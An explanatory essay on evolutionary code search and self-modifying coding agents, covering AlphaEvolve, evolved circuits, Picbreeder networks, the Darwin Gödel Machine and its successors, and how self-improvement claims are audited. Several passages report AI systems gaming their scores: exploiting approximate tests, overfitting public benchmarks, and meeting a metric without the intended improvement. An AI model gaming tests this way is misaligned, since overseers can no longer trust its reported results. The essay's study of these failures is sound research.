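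Finding such a score can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scoring that best led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, usually set up a problem within a few hours.

A language model that proposes good edits can also find flaws in the score. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit approximate tests, such as one that checked a function only at selected points when it had to be positive everywhere. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on tests that the search had not used, and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

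AlphaEvolve can use another language model to judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity. That could extend code evolution to tasks without an exact test, but selection can then favor programs that exploit the judge's flaws. The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues found included unreliable answers from cheap language models.

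## Whether evolved systems are harder to understand

AlphaEvolve produces source code that a programmer can read, whereas older evolutionary methods produce lists of weights, wiring diagrams or raw machine instructions. The argument that an evolved AI could not quickly improve itself depends on its design being too tangled for anyone, including the AI, to follow.

### A circuit that nobody could explain

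The best example in favour of that assumption is an electronic circuit. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip, whose cells can perform different logical operations and pass signals to their neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits of genotype, but it had no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals roughly 100,000 times longer.

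Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Earlier attempts had failed because their scoring depended only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for partial progress. After 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

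To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but didn't establish which.

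The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. At 43°C and 23.5°C, its output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. But a different member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

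Thompson knew the circuit's configuration down to the last bit and still couldn't explain how it worked. One reason is that nothing in the experiment favoured dividing the circuit into parts with restricted interactions, as human engineers do so that they can understand each part separately. The other is that the candidates ran on real silicon, where selection could use any physical effect that raised the score. Software offers much less scope for this, because chip makers design processors so that results depend only on the instructions and the data. An evolved program or neural network can be very tangled, but everything that affects its output is normally in its description.

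### Code that does nothing

Evolved programs also accumulate useless code. In Tierra, for example, over nine-tenths of one 397-instruction program was padding. Selection tolerates padding that costs nothing, and can even favour it. Suppose each offspring gets one random change. If a program has 20 instructions and needs them all, every change hits something it needs. If it also has 80 useless instructions, only one change in five does, so more of its offspring work as well as their parent. (This protection disappears if every instruction has its own chance of mutating, because longer programs then get more mutations.)

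Thompson suspected that the same pressure had made the circuit smaller. Its genotype had a fixed length, so the circuit could become safer from mutation only by depending on fewer cells.

Useless code makes a program harder to read, but a computer can remove much of it by deleting one piece at a time and keeping each deletion that doesn't lower the score. Thompson searched for the important cells in his circuit this way. In one corner of the circuit, however, holding any single cell constant did too little harm for the automatic test to detect, while holding all of them constant did obvious harm. Thompson had to check those cells by watching the output for several minutes at a time.

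### Two networks that draw the same skull

The best evidence that selection can produce orderly designs comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that computed the colour of each point from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents, and a version of NEAT mutated and combined their networks. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. One of the best-known results, a skull, took 74 generations.

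Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the evolved network that draws the skull with one that learned to draw the same picture by gradient training. Because gradient training had failed on the evolved network's original wiring, they first rewrote that network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it until it drew a skull that looked the same.

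Each unit in these networks has an activity level at every point in the picture, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the units had irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Tests on a butterfly and an apple had similar results. For example, changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung only the stem from side to side.

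Kumar and colleagues call the gradient-trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the skull, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this kind of organisation, perhaps even in large language models.

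The evidence about language models is indirect. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that it had a single procedure for adding or just that it had seen more examples.

Three small networks are not much evidence about selection in general. Kumar and colleagues chose the weight changes in their figures to show both methods at their best, though they also published all the others. According to Kumar and colleagues, *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) had already shown that separate controls like these were common in Picbreeder networks. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the gradient-trained network was orderly in some way that looking at single units would miss, but they found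 the same disorder in combinations of units and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

A bigger problem is that the two networks differed in more than the use of selection. The evolved one started small and grew, evolved without a fixed target, and descended from networks whose pictures people liked. People tend to like symmetry, so they may have indirectly selected for orderly networks.

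### Selection with a fixed target

In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley (2011, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*) used Picbreeder's evolutionary software to evolve six of its pictures again, but replaced human selection with a score for each candidate's resemblance to the target picture. They ran the search 20 times per picture, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

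| Target | Successful runs, out of 20 | Average units (original) | Average connections (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | – (9) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | – (25) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 | – (23) | – (57) |

The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a score based on resemblance to a skull would have rejected them. Woolley and Stanley argue that such a score also produces untidy networks, because it rewards small local repairs that each add a little more structure.

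The results support this explanation only weakly. The unsuccessful runs shown in the paper also ended with 14 to 27 units, whatever their target. NEAT may have kept adding units for thousands of generations because nothing penalised size, whereas the original simple pattern had appeared in the first generation. A large network also isn't necessarily fractured. But the experiment shows that selection alone doesn't make a network tidy.

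Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, set no target, as in Picbreeder, but replaced its visitors with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. On their website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, they show the effects of changing single weights in a network bred this way that drew a skull. The picture stayed skull-like and changed fairly smoothly, but no weight clearly controlled a single feature, such as how far the mouth opened. This network was therefore more orderly than the gradient-trained one and less orderly than the one people had bred. The comparison included only one skull network of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

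### Tidier networks from gradient training

Two follow-up studies found that changing a network's wiring or its training goal can reduce fracture. Neither change would be expected to help much if gradients themselves were the cause.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, quantified the single-weight test. They changed each weight slightly, used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object, and calculated the share of weights that passed. After three standard methods of removing surplus weights, gradient-trained networks scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The researchers' own method, which removes units that nearly duplicate others and then retrains the network, scored above zero on all three. The number of layers at which it worked best was different for each picture. The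 measure is imperfect because a weight that does almost nothing also passes.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues added a second network, trained to compress the original network's internal activity. They trained the original network both to do its task and to make that activity easy to compress. On the butterfly, this could produce units with much more regular and symmetrical patterns, though not from every random start.

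They also tested whether this helped a network learn a general rule. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. With a standard penalty on large weights, the network typically took 98,000 steps to solve at least 99 per cent of the other half. Adding the best version of the new method cut this to 8,000. Without the standard penalty, one version of the method failed from seven of eight random starts, so the method isn't reliable yet. But it shows that gradient training can produce more orderly networks when order is part of the goal.

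### When selection favours separate parts

Selection can also produce orderly designs without human judges. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved networks, including logic circuits, while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways, every 20 generations in one set-up. The networks became modular, with parts that worked almost independently, while networks evolved under a fixed goal usually did not.

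For example, one goal might be to output 1 if X differs from Y and Z differs from W. The next might replace "and" with "or". If a circuit has one part for each comparison and another that combines the results, only the combining part has to change, whereas a tangled circuit might need changes throughout.

If each required change has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any offspring, a modular circuit that needs one change gets it in about one offspring in 100, while a tangled circuit that needs five at once gets them in one in 10 billion. A population of 1,000 produces 20,000 offspring in 20 generations, so the modular circuit adapts easily and the tangled one almost never does. Kashtan and Alon similarly suggest that changing goals lead a population to designs that are only a few changes away from good solutions to every goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later studied the effect in a model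 simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

This method has two drawbacks. The goals have to keep changing, or the modularity may disappear. Someone also has to find goals that share subgoals, which is easy for logic circuits but may be hard for general intelligence. A tangled design can still work well. Kashtan's doctoral thesis reports that constant goals typically produced systems that were highly optimised but not modular.

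Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) showed in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that penalizing connections can produce modularity even if the goal stays the same. Suppose a network has eight inputs and eight hidden units, and its task consists of two unrelated halves. Joining every input to every unit takes 64 connections, but two separate groups of four inputs and four units need only 32. Without a penalty, the extra 32 do no harm as long as their effects cancel out, but if each connection slightly lowers fitness, selection removes the extra ones and the two halves separate.

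Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a penalty on connections also produced hierarchy, in which small modules form parts of larger ones. Without the penalty, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical. The networks that evolved with the penalty performed better and adapted faster to new environments. A designer can add such a penalty without knowing how to divide up the task, so it is a more practical way to get readable designs than inventing a series of related goals.

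### Reading a design, tracing it and explaining it

Understanding a design can mean three different things, and people can have one without the others. They may be able to read the design and follow what it does step by step. They may have a record of its ancestry, with the earlier versions, the changes and the scores. Or they may have an explanation of why it works that is good enough to predict what a change would do.

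Code written by a language model is usually readable, and code evolution can keep every ancestor in its archive. The model may also give a reason for an edit, but that reason is a guess made before the test, and a better score doesn't confirm it. In the AlphaEvolve example, one edit both enlarged an image classifier and added a penalty on large weights. If the score rose, someone would have to test the two changes separately to find out what was responsible. A proof that code is correct may not explain why it works. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices by working through the algebra, but this doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

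The evolved weights of any large network are unreadable, but a complete record of their ancestry can take up very little space. With an evolution strategy, the starting weights, settings, random seeds and scores are enough to reconstruct the final model, though they don't show how it solves a problem. The scores for 500 steps with 30 perturbations each take up about 60 kilobytes.

The skull's ancestry is more informative because it explains why the network is symmetrical inside. Symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull, and later pictures inherited it. But the researchers still had to change the weights to find out which one opened the mouth.

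In a large network, weights trained by gradient descent are just as unreadable as evolved ones. Developers can save copies of the weights during training and record the order of the training examples. Each training step also has a reason of sorts, because it follows the gradient. But the gradient doesn't show what a weight contributes to the finished network. To learn that, researchers have to experiment on the network, as they would with an evolved one.

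### Where the tangle comes from

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can give the same outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes inside them. A score based only on outputs can't distinguish between such networks, so it doesn't directly favor the more orderly one, whether the search is evolutionary or not. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that selection causes the disorder. The most fractured networks in these studies came from gradient training, and both gradient and evolutionary methods produced more orderly ones when something besides the final output counted.

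Selection can still make systems harder to understand, by accumulating useless code or using physical effects that no diagram shows. The comparisons also involve very small networks, and nobody has evolved a large language model from scratch to compare with a gradient-trained one. For now, there is no good reason to expect an evolved AI to be much harder to understand than a gradient-trained AI of the same size.

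## What happens when agents rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it, but it doesn't edit its own code. Some other coding agents do. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself, so its gains could build on one another.

### Changing only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a strict version of this idea in *Goedel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the change is worth making. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. One part of the program works on the task while another searches through possible proofs. The machine makes a rewrite when it finds a proof that doing so now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The expected reward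 from continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it.

That guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine may be unable to make some useful changes. A much bigger obstacle in practice is that nobody knows how to prove whether it would help to give a coding agent a tool for running tests, for example. The tool probably would help, but it could cause the agent's language model to make mistakes, depending on how developers trained the model.

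According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), early systems that changed themselves without proofs had to search huge spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights, because they had no language model to suggest sensible edits.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short Python program that gives the model its task and two tools. One tool runs commands. The other displays files and can replace a file, but only as a whole. The agent can edit the Python program but can't change the language model. A round has five steps:

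1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140. (The tests on one of the two benchmarks stopped at 50 tasks.)
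5. The archive stores every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children, one solves 40 per cent and has none, and one solves 20 per cent and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the second agent becomes the parent about 65 per cent of the time and the weakest still gets 11 per cent.

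### What it achieved in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in six programming languages. On SWE-bench, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best open-source agent that people had built with the same Claude model solved 51.0 per cent of the same tasks.

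The evolved changes were the kind a human programmer might make. For example, the editing tool gained the ability to show selected lines and replace a single passage, and the agent began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to pick the best. Two agents in the best agent's lineage had scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage.

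Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. In this table, the Polyglot figures come from the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

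The second row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Letting improved agents make the edits added about 10 points on each benchmark. But although all versions ran for the same number of rounds, those in the second and last rows cost only about $10,000 each on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system. Some of the full system's lead may therefore come from using more computation.

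The evolved SWE-bench agent also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent, and with o3-mini it solved 33.0 per cent, compared with 23.0. The Polyglot agent did not transfer nearly as well. When either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, it was only 1.2 or 1.3 points ahead of the starting agent. Much of what it had evolved therefore probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini. In a side experiment on reducing false statements by the language model, one agent satisfied the measure without making the intended improvement.

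The language models, the tests, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the instructions o1 followed to diagnose failures all stayed fixed. The DGM could therefore evolve only part of its improver. Its agents could get better at carrying out a requested change, but the procedure for choosing which change to request stayed fixed.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is a better ancestor. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the two often don't match. Their system scores an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. If S counts the tasks that members of the clade have solved and F the tasks they have failed, the score is

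S/(S + F).

Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its clade has solved only 30 of 100. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its clade has solved 50 of 100. The DGM would favour A if both had the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

The system also has to allow for clades with few results. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution centred near the clade's success rate. The distribution is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. The agent with the highest number becomes the parent, so an agent with a short record is occasionally chosen, while one whose descendants have failed many times rarely is. The system tests agents one task at a time, so it needn't run a full set of tests on a weak agent.

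Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's exact clade score would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate these scores from descendants it has already built and tested, so the estimate for a new agent is little better than its own test score.

### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a successor to the DGM that could rewrite its whole improver. The system puts two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, or improver, proposes and makes the changes. The meta agent can read the archive and all earlier results, and can edit any of the program's code, including its own.

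This matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't thereby get better at editing code, so the DGM's original argument for recursion fails there. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents for two such tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk, while the final test required a reward for raising its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs of each method:

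| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. The lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, Hyperagents rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the DGM's. The system's main achievement was that it did not need hand adaptation.

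The evolved improvers had added tools for their own work. One kept a record of every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. Another kept notes, recording that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that it should try combining them. The language models, tasks and tests were still fixed, and so was the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

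*Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that the improver still wasted most of its attempts. It added a model that learns to predict what an edit will do, which is part of self-understanding. In the median coding run of 40 generations, new agents solved an average of 29.5 per cent of their ten preliminary tasks, compared with 17.0 per cent for ordinary Hyperagents. The share of new agents that qualified for full testing rose from 5 to 45 per cent.

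### Evaluators that evolve too

All these searches need a test written in advance. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator evolve along with the agents. They can therefore evolve agents for tasks with no automatic score, such as writing papers, and keep raising the standard as the agents improve.

An evaluator that can change freely could start giving higher scores for the same work, so the system restricts when and how it can change. The search runs in epochs, and one frozen evaluator grades all the agents within each epoch. Meanwhile, the search evolves challengers to the evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those cases. The system then erases every score that depended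 on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

In the first coding experiment, the evolving evaluator reviewed code alongside the ordinary tests. The agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and were tested on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. The best agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks held back from the search. A version of the Huxley-Gödel search with fixed evaluators reached 75.0 per cent, and the model in a simple standard agent reached 68.8 per cent. At high effort the simple agent reached 83.0 per cent, so evolution helped about as much as raising the effort setting. The two gains partly added up, as the evolved agent solved 85.7 per cent at high effort. On Polyglot, the evolving evaluator had only a small advantage, with 71.7 per cent against 69.9 per cent for fixed evaluators.

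The results on tasks without an automatic score are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the best evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8 per cent for a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. Finding the best writer took five times as much search, but another writer found with about as much search as the fixed-reviewer one still reached 38.8 per cent. However, one of the four reviewers came from the same search as the best writer, and the strictest outside reviewer accepted only 5 per cent of that writer's papers. No human reviewers assessed the papers.

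The panel that graded mathematical proofs had the same weakness. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, ahead of 4.07 for a system designed by people and 3.73 for a prover evolved with a fixed grader. When the panel's scores excluded the grader that had evolved alongside it, the best evolved prover averaged 4.03, behind the human-designed system at 4.08 but still ahead of the fixed-grader prover at 3.60.

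Evolving the evaluator did correct one bias. A reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate.

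Making the tasks harder can also help. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that wrote computer-checked proofs evolved on problems that became harder as the agents improved. The best agent solved 45.1 per cent of the held-back problems, more than either of the two top agents from a run with 76 fixed problems. Once agents in the fixed run had mastered some problems, later edits mostly preserved or slightly improved performance on those.

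### What other studies check

These systems belong to a fast-growing field with uneven standards. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They recorded which checks each study reported:

| Check | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Testing the final system on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
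| Comparing it with another method on an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Running the whole process at least twice and testing each outcome independently | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Comparing an old and a new improver from the same start on an equal budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver (15%) |

The true figures may be lower. A language model made the first judgement about each study, and people reviewed only some of them. In a random sample that people reviewed, 45 per cent of these studies used fresh tasks and 14 per cent tested repeated runs. However, researchers may have done checks they didn't report.

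### Why the best of many scores is too high

Fresh tasks matter because the winning agent's score in a search is partly luck. Suppose ten equally good agents, each with an even chance of solving any task, take a test of ten tasks and score 4, 5, 7, 3, 6, 5, 8, 4, 5 and 3. The average is 5, but the search picks the agent that scored 8. On ten new tasks, that agent would solve 5 on average. If many groups of ten such agents took this test, the best score in each group would average about 7.4.

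More candidates make this worse. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a search scores 100 equally good agents, the original and 99 variants, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The best score is again about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but here the whole lead is due to chance. On a 50-task test, the score of an agent that solves half the tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the search would show an average gain of about 18 points without any improvement. It would also accept about four changes along the way, each scoring higher than the last. With 200 tasks, the false gain would be about 9 points.

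Candidates usually attempt the same tasks, so their errors are not fully independent and the false gain is often smaller, but it still occurs in practice. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers retested 23 winning candidates, and 19 had scored higher on the first evaluation than on the average of the later ones.

The DGM's Polyglot results show a similar drop. The starting agent solved 14.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search and 14.2 per cent of the full benchmark. The winner solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. Most of the gain was real, but it shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5. The likely causes are luck and the agents' adaptation to the 50 tasks, since o1 based its suggestions on the agents' failures at them.

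A more recent system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, lost more of its improvement on other benchmarks. Evolution raised its score on its own 60 tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, but the same agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. In the same study, an agent that the Huxley-Gödel search had evolved scored 3.4 points lower on one of those benchmarks than before evolution.

Ranking agents cautiously reduces the effect of luck but doesn't replace a test on new tasks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine ranks agents by a low estimate of their ability, chosen so that their true ability has only a small chance of being lower. With that chance set at 5 per cent, an agent that has solved 9 tasks out of 10 gets an estimate of 64 per cent, while one that has solved 80 out of 100 gets 73 per cent and ranks higher.

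Repeating the whole run shows whether the process works reliably or found one lucky line of descent. Three DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the main result was not a fluke. But the average is close to the 38.0 per cent that the main run scored on the tasks used in its search, so it probably has the same upward bias. Repeated runs are rare mainly because of the cost. Three more DGM runs on SWE-bench would have cost about $66,000.

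### The swap test

Fresh tasks and repeated runs cannot show that an improver has become better at improving. The improver and the system it works on change together during a run, so a large gain late in the run might come from either. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first system and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first and a later one on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, although they are equally good. A better improver can also look worse, because it may achieve less on a system that is already close to a perfect score.

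A swap test compares an old improver with its updated version. Researchers give each one a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, then test the resulting systems on fresh tasks. In one such test, of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver met this standard. Three favoured the newer improver. The fourth tested a program called STOP, whose improved version helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² also underwent a swap test, although its developers didn't claim a better improver. Its evolved and human-designed improvers each ran three times, and the two sets of runs ended with scores of 0.780 and 0.782.

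Another seven studies, like the DGM experiments, compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it couldn't. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. But the two runs soon have different systems to work on, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver would do better than an earlier one on the same system.

The best evidence for a better improver is more recent than the audit. Hyperagents had seemed to learn skills that carried over to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues didn't count that experiment as a swap test, because the evolved improver had brought its own task agent along. In a revision of November 2026, Zhang and colleagues moved the two parts separately. They then froze the improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader:

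| Parts taken from the earlier run | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The first and third rows amount to a swap test in which both improvers had the same number of rounds, though not necessarily the same amount of computation. From the same starting point, the evolved improver did far better than the original on a kind of task it had never worked on. Some of the difference arose because the starting grader again scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix even that.

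The advantage was much smaller in a longer experiment where the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved agents reached a median of 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved improver gave the search a faster start, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a better final result.

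For self-improvement to accelerate, each new improver would have to beat the last by a growing margin. Testing this would require a series of swap tests comparing the second improver with the first, the third with the second, and so on. Zhang and colleagues did not run such a series, and they say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

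## Whether self-improvement requires self-understanding

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on real programming problems, although its agents could not read the weights of their language model and edited only the short Python program around it. This counts against premise 3 of the argument about evolved systems, that a system must be able to predict what a change to its own workings would do before it can improve itself fast. The example is not conclusive, because a Python program is easy to read and how much a system must understand depends on what it changes.

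### Four routes to a better successor

A system that relies on understanding to edit its own weights has to know which weights produce a behaviour and what else changing them will affect. People have this kind of knowledge mainly for tiny networks, such as the one that draws the Picbreeder skull.

Editing the readable code around a model's fixed weights takes programming skill and some knowledge of how the model behaves, such as which instructions it tends to ignore. A record of failed tasks supplies much of this knowledge. The editing doesn't require knowing how the weights cause the behaviour.

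Designing a new training run requires knowing how the data, architecture and reward affect what a network learns, and judging whether a result from a small run will hold in a large one. This is knowledge about training in general, and experiments can supply it. Two hundred trial runs, each using a thousandth of the full run's compute, together use a fifth of it. An evolved AI could apply this knowledge to set up a better evolutionary search, or to train its successor with gradient descent instead.

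Blind trial with selection needs only copies, random changes and a score. People who fine-tune a language model with an evolution strategy use their knowledge to design the score, without knowing what any of the model's billions of weights do.

Premise 3 is true almost by definition for insightful edits to weights, but it is false for blind trial and error wherever tests need few resources and measure partial progress. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether rewriting code and designing training runs can improve a system quickly without an understanding of its weights.

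### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the most developed recent case for self-understanding. It starts from a puzzle that John von Neumann studied in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants that are as complex as they are, or more so. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a critical level of complexity can build others as complex as themselves or more complex, while those below it can build only simpler ones.

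His design for a machine above the threshold has a blueprint and three other parts. A constructor builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier duplicates blueprints, and a controller runs the other two in order. The copier first duplicates the machine's own blueprint. The constructor then builds a new machine from the original, and the controller attaches the copy to the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. If a random change alters an inessential part of the blueprint, the descendants inherit it, so evolution can begin.

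Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI. They suggest that below some level of self-modelling, a system that keeps changing itself accumulates errors and stops improving, while above it each round can bring a real gain. They cite as evidence that most of today's self-improvement loops level off quickly. Language models that revise their own reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse.

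### What the mathematics proves

It may seem impossible for a program to contain a complete description of itself, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that there is no such obstacle. Let f be any computable rule that turns each program into another program, and let φₑ stand for what program e computes. Then there is always some program e for which

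φₑ ≃ φ_f(e),

which means that e and its transformed version f(e) behave identically. It follows that, whatever one wants a program to do with a piece of source code, some program does it with its own.

The trick is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as data. Here is an example in English: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole example again. The quoted half corresponds to von Neumann's blueprint and the unquoted half to the working parts.

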